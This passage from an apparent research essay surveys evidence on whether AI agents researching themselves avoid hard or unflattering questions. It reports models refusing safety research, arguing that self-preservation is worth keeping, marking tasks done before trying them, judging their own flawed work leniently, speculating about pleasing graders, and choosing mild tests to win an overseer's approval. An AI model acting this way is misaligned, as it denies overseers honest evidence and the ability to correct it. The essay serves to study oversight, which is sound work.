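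- whether an AI system that learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error makes internal plans;
- whether a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure, so that its outputs in one context can be approximated from its outputs in others;
- how recurrent neural networks, which process inputs one step at a time, keep track of when something happened.

They gave the agents the main question and the materials to investigate it, such as a trained model, but withheld the paper's findings and cut off web access. Before any runs, they divided each paper's main findings into ten to twelve parts. After each run, another AI system combined the agents' work into a report, and GPT-5.5 checked which parts the report stated and supported with evidence. One of the box-pushing paper's authors made 66 of the same judgements without seeing GPT-5.5's, and agreed with it on 64.

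Du and Chung ran each task three times and did the same with two other research systems. Codex Multiagent-v2, from OpenAI, has one agent that delegates work to others. AI Scientist-v2 runs a centrally controlled search through possible experiments, and Du and Chung tried it with three models. Both systems had at least as much time for experiments as Station did on average. The table shows the share of withheld findings each system recovered.

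| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in the box-pushing system | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The pattern within each task is more informative about question choice than the averages. On the language model task, Station recovered all the basic findings that established the structure, 93% of the findings about whether relationships between contexts carry over to new text, and 19% of the findings about how the structure could help predict or generate text. The other systems recovered 86% to 97% of the basic findings and very little else. Du and Chung say these systems kept describing the structure without asking what followed from it, which suggests a stronger streetlight effect.

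The drift looks most like the "number-go-up" research Carlsmith describes in the recurrent network task, which gave agents the most freedom. The source paper explains how networks store and forget information over time. The agents often tried instead to improve the networks' memory performance, which has a clear score to guide the next experiment. They recovered only 7% of the findings about how some networks abruptly drop outdated information.

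A missing finding doesn't prove that the agents avoided the question, because they may have asked it and failed. On the box-pushing task, they were good at locating the system's internal concepts but struggled to change its behavior by altering them, which sounds more like a limit of skill than avoidance. Recovery scores combine the agents' choice of questions with their ability to answer them, and judging from the records, both seem to have contributed.

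#### Supervisor and Meta Reflection

Du and Chung expected agents to abandon hard questions, so they added two mechanisms to Station. One is the *Supervisor*, an agent that holds the others to the research directions they have proposed. It works like this:

1. When an agent running on a GPT model publishes a paper and nobody holds the role, that agent becomes Supervisor and can no longer run experiments or publish.
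2. After an initial period of working alone, every other agent sends the Supervisor a proposal. The proposal describes a research direction, explains why a serious human researcher would care about it, and commits the agent to it for at least 60 ticks.
3. The Supervisor usually approves the proposal, and then checks by mail every 10 ticks or so that the agent is keeping to it.
4. If the agent asks to change direction early, the Supervisor refuses unless continuing is genuinely impossible.
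5. After the 60 ticks, the agent can extend its project or propose a new one.

The Supervisor is not allowed to suggest research questions, and Du and Chung tell it not to examine the first proposal too closely. These rules encourage an agent to persist with a question more than to choose a difficult one. An agent could propose an easy question, give a plausible reason for its importance and work on it for 60 ticks with the Supervisor's approval.

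*Meta Reflection* deals more directly with what the agents choose. Every 50 ticks, each agent stops work and answers a prompt drawn at random from a pool. For three turns, the system replaces the agent's model with GPT-5.5, which Du and Chung had found more neutral in judging the value of research. GPT-5.5 has to review the agent's recent work as an outside human expert. Some prompts are about whether the agent has changed direction too readily or stuck with one method for too long. Another is about "attractor tasks", which absorb effort but rarely lead to discoveries, such as building endless diagnostic tools or making small changes to the best existing method. The agent then returns to work and is supposed to follow the advice.

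In one case, an agent was analysing how the box-pushing system represents walls and corridors, which never move and have little to do with planning. It recognised the problem during the reflection, then applied the same analysis to the movable boxes.

To test the mechanisms, Du and Chung removed both and ran the box-pushing task three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, with a marked drop in the findings that required agents to build on earlier results. Average project length fell from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. Because they never removed just one mechanism, the experiment can't show which one helped, or whether either would work alone. They also report that agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of 92 reflections. It is hard to know how much of this the reflections caused, because there is no matching figure for agents that hadn't just reflected, and particularly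 since the Supervisor was stopping most agents from changing direction anyway.

Even without the mechanisms, Station recovered three times as many findings as the best other system on that task. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps its mixture of models or its agents' freedom to work independently, though Du and Chung don't claim to know which.

Even with both mechanisms, the agents proposed many questions that an expert thought were poor. Du and Chung asked an author of the box-pushing paper to rate 24 proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on minor details and that resolving these would reveal little about the main question. This was one person's opinion, and the sample left out the proposals that matched the paper, which were presumably among the best.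 Nobody rated human proposals for comparison.

#### What Station leaves open

People set the main question in every task and prepared the materials, so the agents chose only the sub-questions. The agents also studied other systems and had nothing at stake in the answers. An agent that decides what to study about itself has much more room to drift, so the Station results may understate the problem.

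However, the scoring could exaggerate it. Du and Chung acknowledge that an agent would get no credit for good questions the original researchers had never considered. Chung also co-wrote the box-pushing paper, the source for the task that tested the two mechanisms, and Du and Chung don't say which of that paper's authors provided the ratings. They fixed the list of findings before the runs, so they couldn't adjust it to the results, but it still reflected their own view of what mattered.

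Some of the models may also have seen the source papers in training, since the box-pushing paper appeared in April 2025 and the models' training cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. That would raise Station's scores, but the other systems used the same models and still did badly.

In another test, with no source paper to match, the agents did make what Du and Chung believe is a new discovery. The agents were investigating how one language model can pass a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through unrelated training data like strings of numbers. They found that the transfer sometimes fails when training adjusts all of the second model's layers but works when it adjusts only the early ones. Du and Chung repeated this with five animals and got the same result each time. So agents in Station don't always stop at easy descriptions, though here too people had supplied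 the topic and suggested some general directions.

### Agents that settled too early

In Station, agents tended to leave hard questions too soon. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed a related failure, in which agents commit too soon to an approach that isn't working. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agents' papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

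For one question, about the personas that language models adopt, the agent planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration. It tried one method, got some basic positive results, found them good enough, and settled on that method after five hours without testing the others.

The other agent had to design a way to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

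Kirgis and colleagues report that these agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis, and the reviewers thought the early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents drifted toward easier questions with each setback. David Africa, who worked on one of the original papers, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and reduced their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. An overseer who looked only at an agent's initial plan would miss this drift.

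The choice of data is the clearest sign of a streetlight effect. Both agents relied on examples they had picked by hand or generated, which are quick to obtain. The agent working on tables used data with real changes only in a final set of experiments. The experiments answered an easier question than the one still stated on the title page.

Kirgis and colleagues then gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent found and used a real dataset, but it spent most of its time moving between hypotheses and used up its budget in little more than two days, so it could barely test the one it chose. Adequate tests were again lacking, but poor planning explains this better than ease does.

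Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The instructions also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged them to present a weak negative result as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues describe the failures mainly as a lack of creativity and judgement, and they disclose that some of the team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit.

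Their results are also a reason for caution about Station's Supervisor. A rule that makes agents persist would have helped the agent that dropped its hypotheses after small tests, but not the one that settled on its first method after five hours, because that agent was already persisting. Committing an agent to a question seems useful only if somebody has checked that the question is worth investigating.

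### Whether tractable questions are the right ones to start with

Still, researchers often have good reason to begin with what they can measure, because a hard question may take a month and yield nothing. Du and Chung built this idea into Station with a reflection prompt about how human researchers rarely tackle a difficult question directly and often solve a simpler one first.

The earlier pool of 10,000 questions gives a rough idea of when it makes sense to favor easy questions. In that pool, 4% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones would reveal a flaw. If a hard question takes more than 7.5 times as long as an easy one, the agent will find more flaws per hour by asking easy questions. But if each flaw behind a hard question is ten times as serious, hard questions remain the better use of time until they take 75 times as long. An agent that counts flaws and an overseer who worries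 about serious ones could therefore disagree about whether a question is worth asking, even if both calculate correctly.

The stronger argument for studying easy questions is that they can make hard ones answerable. Carlsmith gives the example of testing methods for supervising AI work that people can't judge directly. Researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers can check the answers against the withheld results, and a method that passes might later help people judge work for which no answer is available. An agent studying itself could do something similar. It might first measure whether it admits to bugs that someone has planted in its code, then use what it learned to look for concealment in its ordinary work.

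The main concern is whether the agent goes on to the harder question. The agent in Station that turned from walls to boxes did so only after a prompt told it to review its work. In genetics, convenient starting points still dominated the literature decades later, and Stoeger and colleagues estimate that at current rates it would take at least another fifty years to study every gene adequately. An overseer who has to decide next month whether to approve a system can't wait for an agent to finish with the easy questions.

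More time may not be enough either. The agents in Station had recovered an average of 61.2% of the withheld findings after 100 ticks, and 62.7% after another 200.

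## Neglect of questions that could expose the system's own flaws

Some unflattering questions are easy to investigate. For example, an agent could plant bugs in code many times a day to check whether a system admits its mistakes. An agent whose only bias is toward easy questions should ask this one, and it should skip hard questions whether or not they are unflattering. If an agent neglects unflattering questions even when they are easy, something other than ease must explain it.

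### Four routes to the same gap

An agent may have a *blind spot*, meaning that the flaw a question would expose also keeps the agent from thinking of the question. A model that regards agreeing with people as ordinary politeness may never wonder whether its politeness misleads them. In *learned avoidance*, the agent could think of the question, but training has steered it away, either by rewarding reassuring results or by making it decline work that looks sensitive. In *leniency*, the agent judges its own conduct too kindly, so it reads a log that contains a problem and sees nothing to follow up. Only *deliberate omission* requires a hidden aim, which the agent protects by leaving out a question whose answer would threaten it.

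A blind spot should persist when the agent studies another system, because the agent lacks the idea whichever system it studies. Learned avoidance should vary with how people word the work and what purpose they give for it. Leniency should shrink when the agent doesn't recognise the conduct as its own. But all three produce the negative covariance described earlier by making the agent less likely to select questions that would reveal flaws, so an overseer who sees only the agenda can't tell which one is responsible.

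### Asking a model what is missing

Blind spots are hard to document, and the most relevant evidence comes from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish on a model's capabilities and safety tests. For its card on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to check whether a near-final draft of the alignment section misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment.

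Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and found no false statements, but it pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, which roughly means giving the training process what it rewards instead of doing what the task is for. This gap bore directly on one of the draft's most reassuring conclusions. During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how graders would score its work, which Anthropic considered the most concerning trend it saw, but Anthropic had concluded that this did not lead to worse outward behaviour. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements.

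This counts against the idea that Claude models can't think of unflattering questions about Claude models. But Mythos Preview may have found the point in a Slack discussion instead of coming up with it. Anthropic had asked it to compare the draft with Slack discussions, so it had little reason to look for questions that no one at the company had raised. It was also reviewing tests of a different model.

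Anthropic also had to tell Mythos Preview not to read earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it found the review from the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 also has a section for Claude's review of the assessment. Successive reviews of this kind may be less independent than they look.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects more generally that the card's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If the whole family has a blind spot, the model under test and the models that investigate and review it will all miss the same flaws.

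### Safety research that models decline

There is more evidence for learned avoidance, most of it from tests of whether models will help with safety research at all. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. Each scenario combined a research goal with a method, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor. Some goals were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics, and others concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. The team also varied whether the assistant was working on itself or on another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. Another AI model played the user and simulated the computer system.

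Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 did not show this pattern. The goal of the research had the most influence on refusals. The two models that refused often sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping, or that a change was too sweeping for an AI system to make without human approval.

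The models also sometimes objected to taking part in their own training. Overall, though, they refused about as often when the subject was a different model. If they were protecting themselves, they should have refused more when they were the subject, so the result fits a learned aversion to certain topics better than self-interest. It isn't conclusive, because a self-interested model might also refuse if it expected the other model to replace it.

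When the models worked alone, they often marked a task as complete before attempting it. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes did the work.

The scenarios probably exaggerate how often this would happen in ordinary research. Souly and colleagues chose the safety goals partly because earlier versions of two of the models had reacted unusually to them. The model playing the user also had instructions to find misbehaviour, so it sometimes made a harmless task sound sinister. But Sonnet 4.5 also refused two requests in the team's own work. It declined to help format text that described the scenarios, and it refused to edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It agreed to the edits once a researcher had written a file explaining why the research was important, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused.

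Some of these refusals may also reflect good judgement, since many overseers would want a model to ask for human approval before it alters its own training data.

Someone else had assigned these tasks, so each refusal left a record. An agent with the same aversion that sets its own agenda will leave the question out, so there will be no refusal to record.

#### How the refusals have moved

The aversion can weaken quickly from one model to the next. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a follow-up with 297 scenarios, reports almost no refusals from Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7. In the full report of the same title, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that all the models sometimes completed tasks only in part, which a count of refusals would miss. The models could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have cooperated more than they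 otherwise would. In Anthropic's test of single requests for help with safety research, Opus 4.8 had the lowest refusal rate of any recent Claude model.

Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused safety research, but in *RefusalBench* (2026) it refused harmless biology questions 91.7% of the time, across 12 prompts asked five times each. Those questions had nothing to do with the model's own flaws, so a refusal to investigate something doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hiding flaws.

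*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles and safe options, excludes Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because so many of its responses were refusals. The refusal rate was 70% in scenarios about AI-specific topics such as computing power and training, compared with 33% in scenarios about people. The refusals may have come from a safety filter, and they depended heavily on wording. On one task about autonomy, the rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the safe option did. Because of the exclusion, the study doesn't show how a recent model behaves in the situations it was designed to examine.

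#### Gentler experiments

A model can also agree to build an experiment but change its design. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) asked five models to build experiments on other models that could harm the subjects, if models have any welfare. In 29% of the experiments with impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the subject a way to leave, although nobody had asked for one. Cassel and colleagues saw no covert attempts to undermine the research. Still, a subject that leaves early may never show the behaviour the experiment was meant to reveal.

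The stated purpose of an experiment affected how often the models added protections here too. They added some protection in 3% of the impossible-task experiments that measured reward hacking, 33% of those that measured emotional instability, and 43% of those that a user requested out of curiosity. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more consideration for models from their own family, on average across seven settings, only one of which involved designing experiments. An agent that studies its own copies might therefore test them more gently than it would test other models.

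#### Reassuring results

Training that rewards reassuring research could also teach avoidance, but there seems to be no comparable experiment on that. Anthropic reports that when early Claude models failed to mention something important, they usually hadn't noticed it. Recent models are increasingly likely to notice and still not bring it up, perhaps because adjusting to the new information would be inconvenient. If that is right, avoidance may replace blind spots as models become more capable. Opus 4.8 never misreported flawed results in Anthropic's test of this problem, but Anthropic describes its tests in this area as relatively simple "toy" evaluations.

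### Judging its own work kindly

Leniency is easier to test because a researcher can show a model the same action twice and change only who appears to have taken it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues did this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the other conditions, the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one.

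In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how correct the patches were. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. When models rated the patches in a new conversation, they rated a working patch above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 89% when they rated a patch in the same reply in which they wrote it, and to 92% when they rated it in the next reply. In both cases, the ratings were inflated mainly for patches that failed.

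The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, hidden instructions in the code had led a model to write an insecure patch. The model was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared to have leaked the document itself.

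Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, not choices of questions, but ratings can easily affect which questions an agent chooses. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 records of its own work, 50 of which contain a serious mistake, and investigates whatever it rates as risky. If it would flag 45 of those mistakes in someone else's work but only 25 in its own, it will miss 20 investigations it should have made. It won't be avoiding them deliberately, since it will see no reason to investigate.

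Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code and the conversation implied that it had. The bias often vanished when another model had written the code.

This makes one of Anthropic's reassuring results less informative. Anthropic showed its models transcripts labelled as the work of either Claude or another AI system, though a weaker model had produced them all. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable favouritism, and Opus 4.7 favoured Claude by at most 0.4 points out of 10. But this test relies on a label attached to someone else's work, a setting in which Khullar and colleagues also found little bias. It provides little evidence about an agent that reviews what it did an hour ago.

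Khullar and colleagues cite similar work by Tsui and colleagues (2025), who found that models correct errors in outside text but not identical errors in their own. This is called the "self-correction blind spot", but it is closer to leniency, since the models can evidently recognise the errors.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce this leniency, but moving the material to a new conversation mostly avoids it, so it may be the easiest cause to correct. The tests used short and fairly simple conversations, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be over a week of self-study.

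### An interested investigator who never lies

Economists have studied investigators who favour a particular verdict, report every result truthfully, and influence the outcome only by choosing what to test. The theory applies equally to an agent that has no hidden aim but, because training rewarded approval, chooses what to test as if it wanted approval.

The classic treatment is "Bayesian Persuasion", a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which an investigator chooses a test, the decision-maker knows exactly how it works, and both see the result. Suppose an overseer thinks a system has a 60% chance of being reliable, and will approve it only if that chance reaches 80%. A perfect test would lead to approval 60% of the time.

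Now suppose the agent chooses a milder test, which all reliable systems and 37.5% of unreliable systems pass. The chance of a pass is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75. After a pass, the chance that the system is reliable is 0.6 / 0.75 = 80%, which is just enough for approval. The agent has raised the chance of approval from 60% to 75% without saying anything false.

The overseer has the right probability, but the test was useless. At exactly 80%, approving the system is worth no more than rejecting it, so on average the overseer does no better than by rejecting the system without a test. A perfect test would have prevented the mistaken approvals, which occur 15% of the time.

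#### When selection helps the overseer

In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether the highest results in a batch tell a decision-maker more or less than the same number of random ones. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who can either ask questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. Letting the candidate choose doesn't always make the exam less informative.

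Suppose a test result equals a system's true quality plus a random error, and the errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent runs ten tests and reports only the best result, that result will be about 1.54 too high on average. But the best of ten varies less than a single result, with a standard deviation of about 0.59, so an overseer who knows about the selection can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random test would give. If the overseer mistakes the reported result for a random one, they will greatly overestimate the system's quality.

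The effect of selection depends on the distribution of the errors. Di Tillio and colleagues express the condition through the *reverse hazard rate*, which is the probability density at a given result divided by the probability of a result no higher than that. If the ratio of this rate at a high result to the rate at a low one rises with the system's true quality (the rate is then *log-supermodular*), selection always helps the decision-maker. Normal errors meet this condition. If the ratio falls with quality (*log-submodular*), selection always does harm. This happens with exponentially distributed errors, which make large lucky results more common. If a single result with such errors has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.24.

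In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues state the result for selection that the evaluator anticipates, and they treat uncertain and unanticipated selection separately. An overseer will often be in one of those two worse positions, not knowing how many questions the agent considered or how well it could predict the answers. A record of the questions it tried and dropped would therefore be valuable. But the calculation also assumes that all the tests measure the same quality. If the agent tested only arithmetic, even a full record wouldn't be enough, because correcting the arithmetic score can't show whether the system hides its mistakes.

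### What sponsors choose to study

The closest human parallel is company-funded research. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of how companies influence which questions researchers ask. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, 19 of the 36 articles reviewed showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that it can sell.

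A preference for marketable topics resembles the drift toward whatever brings rewards, and needn't involve hiding anything. In another study, of projects sponsored by the food industry, Fabbri and colleagues found a pattern that looks more like avoidance. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the projects focused on lack of physical activity as a health risk, and 10% on eating highly processed foods. Research on exercise can be accurate and useful and still draw attention away from the sponsor's products. But these percentages don't show what the same scientists would have studied with public money.

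A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded drug trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Companies could avoid asking whether a competitor's drug worked as well or better. An AI agent could do something similar by comparing a new model only with its predecessor.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides of the debate over whether commercial ties distort academic agendas, and criticises them all for relying on case studies or on surveys and interviews. Surveys and interviews may not reveal the bias, because researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choices. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* suggests one reason they may not notice, which is that even small gifts can create a sense of obligation that works unconsciously.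 An overseer who asks an agent why it skipped a question has the same difficulty, since the agent may give a sincere explanation that is wrong.

Neglect of a question is a worse problem when an AI agent is responsible than when a company is, because there may be no one else with the access or computing time to investigate what the agent left out. If a food company doesn't fund a study of processed food, a public university still can.

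### When the instructions ask for flaws

Models can be quite good at finding flaws in related models when instructed to look, which is the best reason to doubt that neglect is a fixed tendency. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8 and used tools running on Opus 4.7 to summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. The most notable finding was that in about one in a thousand training episodes, Opus 4.8 considered how to please a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

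Anthropic also had two Claude models investigate Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 sessions, and they found that it would occasionally help with extreme misuse. But the scenarios came from a list of about 1,300 that was mostly written by hand, so the result is stronger evidence that models can pursue an unflattering question than that they would choose to. Automated Capability Discovery, a method in which one model invents test tasks for another, gives the investigating model more choice and also turns up failures.

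Neglect may therefore depend a good deal on what the overseer asks for. The explanatory file that changed Sonnet 4.5's position and the effect of a stated purpose in the welfare experiments both suggest this. If learned avoidance is the main problem, an instruction to look for failures might fix much of it. The instruction should help less with a blind spot, because the agent can look only for failures it can imagine. It may also not help with leniency, because a lenient agent may look in the right place and see nothing wrong.

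An overseer could test this by giving the same agent a week of computing time twice, once to find out how reliable it is and once to find out how it fails, and then comparing what it chose to investigate each time. No one seems to have published such an experiment on an agent that studies itself.

### Telling the routes apart

Suppose an agent's agenda has no question about whether the agent admits mistakes. The overseer could show the agent the agenda and ask for the ten most important omissions. The limit matters because a list of a thousand would include almost anything. If the question still doesn't appear, the overseer could add it to a list of others and ask the agent to rank them by how much the answers would affect the decision at hand. Changing one condition at a time would then help identify the cause of the omission.

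| Route | Can the agent write the missing question? | How does it rank the question? | What should change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | No, even with broad hints | Unpredictably, once someone supplies it | Asking a model from a different family |
| Learned avoidance | Yes, when asked for gaps | Low, or high but still absent from its next agenda | A different purpose, or an instruction to look for failures |
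| Leniency | Yes, when asked for gaps | Low, because it sees no sign of a problem | Showing it the same records in a new conversation, as a stranger's work |
| Deliberate omission | Possibly | Unpredictably | Nothing reliable, since the answers could imitate any other row |

Claude Opus 4.5 identified the problems its users reported as soon as someone asked directly, so by this test they don't look like blind spots. They could reflect avoidance or leniency, and the users didn't say whether a new conversation would have made a difference.

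Neglect may have more than one cause at once. An agent might rate its handover notes too kindly and also have learned that reports of concealment displease its supervisors, so a new conversation would only partly reduce the neglect. A low ranking can also be correct. If people who know the system well would rank the question just as low, its absence isn't a sign of neglect.

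## Favourite topics and repeated questions

An agent may also, without any motive, keep returning to the same topics and leave out other questions, even ones that are easy to investigate and have no bearing on its own flaws. Its training may have made it much more likely to ask some questions than others, its notes may lead it back to last week's subject, and its copies may all have the same habits.

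### How an agenda narrows by habit

A language model writes a question one word or word fragment at a time, and it tends to pick words that often appeared in similar text during training. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent, running on the small model Qwen3-4B, that set its own tasks over many runs. The agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that test for square numbers, all common tasks in training data. It didn't explore its own files unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

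Sampling settings can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. A lower *temperature* makes a model favour its most likely outputs more strongly, and developers often run agents at low temperatures to make them reliable. At temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model would choose one topic 30% of the time and each of 14 others 5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the first topic's share rises to 99.8%. This example is simplified, because real topics take more than one word to name.

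Training for assigned tasks may also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures the share of key objects, locations and states that an agent discovers in simulated environments when it has 100 steps and no task. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks cut this share from 28.5% to 18.8%.

Bad record-keeping is one way notes can cause repetition. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues studied sometimes didn't record a finished task, or recorded the result but not the task, and then set itself the same task in the next run. When a user asked for something new, it complied once but soon lost the request because it hadn't saved it.

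Accurate notes can also narrow an agenda if the agent treats them as a guide to what matters. Suppose two equally good topics each appear once in an agent's notes. Each round, the agent picks a topic with probability proportional to how often it appears in the notes, then adds another mention of that topic. After 100 rounds, every split between the two topics is equally likely, so there is a 22% chance that one has received at least 90 of the 100 questions. An agent that chose by coin toss would almost never produce such a lopsided split.

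An overseer could test whether an agent's favourite topic comes from training or from its own notes by restarting it with empty notes. The agent should return to the same topic if the preference came from training, but may well settle on a different one if the preference grew out of the notes.

Favouring certain topics for reasons unrelated to where the flaws lie doesn't bias an AI system's estimate of its flaw rate, but it makes the estimate less reliable, because questions on the same topic tend to have similar answers. For example, if the system asks 25 questions on each of four topics, and answers on the same topic have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 questions give about as much information as 100 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 29 independent questions.

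### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what models choose to do when nobody gives them a task. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the agent could think, save and search its memories, and message a human operator, and it then wrote a note that opened the next cycle. He told the agents in the prompt that they could do what they wanted.

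In seven of the 18 runs, the agents built projects. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, devised a new version of an algorithm inspired by them, and wrote a simulation that it could not run. In four runs, the agents experimented on their own cognition. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead, so it switched to predicting the type of action it would take. In the other seven runs, the agents theorised about their own nature. One running on Claude Opus 4.1 moved from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity, to theories of consciousness.

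GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all three of their runs, and Opus 4.1 theorised in all three. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro divided their runs between experiments and theories, and Grok 4 produced one project, one experiment and one theory. If the choice of model made no difference, any one model's three runs would match about 13% of the time, and three or more of the six models would have matching runs only about 3% of the time. So the habits are probably real, but three runs per model is a very small sample.

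The low temperatures, from 0 to 0.2, must have made the runs more alike, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at 0 and was the least consistent. The categories are also broad. Szeider counts one Opus 4.1 run as theorising although it included "forgetting experiments", and GPT-5's projects had different subjects. The system warned agents when their reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, but this rarely happened within ten cycles. These models seem to have favoured a kind of work more than a particular question.

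Eleven of the 18 runs were about the agent itself, but Szeider describes no run in which the agent tested whether it hides mistakes, misleads people or behaves differently under observation. He describes only three runs in detail and most of the others in a phrase, so some may have included such a test. The nearest thing to a discovered flaw came from the Opus 4.1 agent, which had been drawing analogies between itself and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It admitted a tendency toward "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections", but only after the operator challenged the analogy.

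The operator may have influenced the agendas in other ways. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 each sent about eight messages per run, while o3 sent fewer than one. The operator told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. Nobody had asked any of the six models to look for safety problems. All six date from April to August 2025.

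*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a larger study, suggests that such habits carry over to more realistic settings. The researchers placed ten mostly small or older models among the files of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing, and recorded 2,400 runs. Three of the four prompts left the agent free to choose what to do. Each model's outputs tended to be similar, and outputs varied more between models than between prompts. The agents spent 27.3% of their turns rereading files. However, a run could last 50 turns and the files changed only if the agent changed them, so an agent that didn't stop would eventually run out of new material.

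Most of these agents also noticed problems far more often than they worked on them. Kozachek and Srivastava had planted problems in the files, such as gaps in the records. When a further prompt asked the agents to see what needed doing, nine of the models named at least one problem in 59% of their runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on one in 87% of its runs.

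### When one model sets and answers the questions

Automated Capability Discovery comes closer to an agent choosing questions about itself. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, made one model the question-setter and another the subject, and in their main experiment GPT-4o played both parts. Each round works like this:

1. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It shows the question-setter a sample.
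2. The question-setter proposes a new type of task. It writes two examples, instructions for the subject and code to score the answers, which can call on GPT-4o to judge open-ended ones. It can revise the proposal up to five times after seeing how the subject does.
3. The system finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If not, the system discards it.
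4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system archives the task as a capability or a failure.

After 5,000 rounds, which cost about $450, GPT-4o had produced 1,330 new types of task, which software grouped into 25 clusters by similarity. Lu and colleagues then used a weaker model, Llama 3-8B, as the subject, and in another experiment used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the question-setter. The failure rates in the table below come from adding up their results for each cluster.

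| Question-setter | Subject | New types of task | Clusters | Share the subject failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
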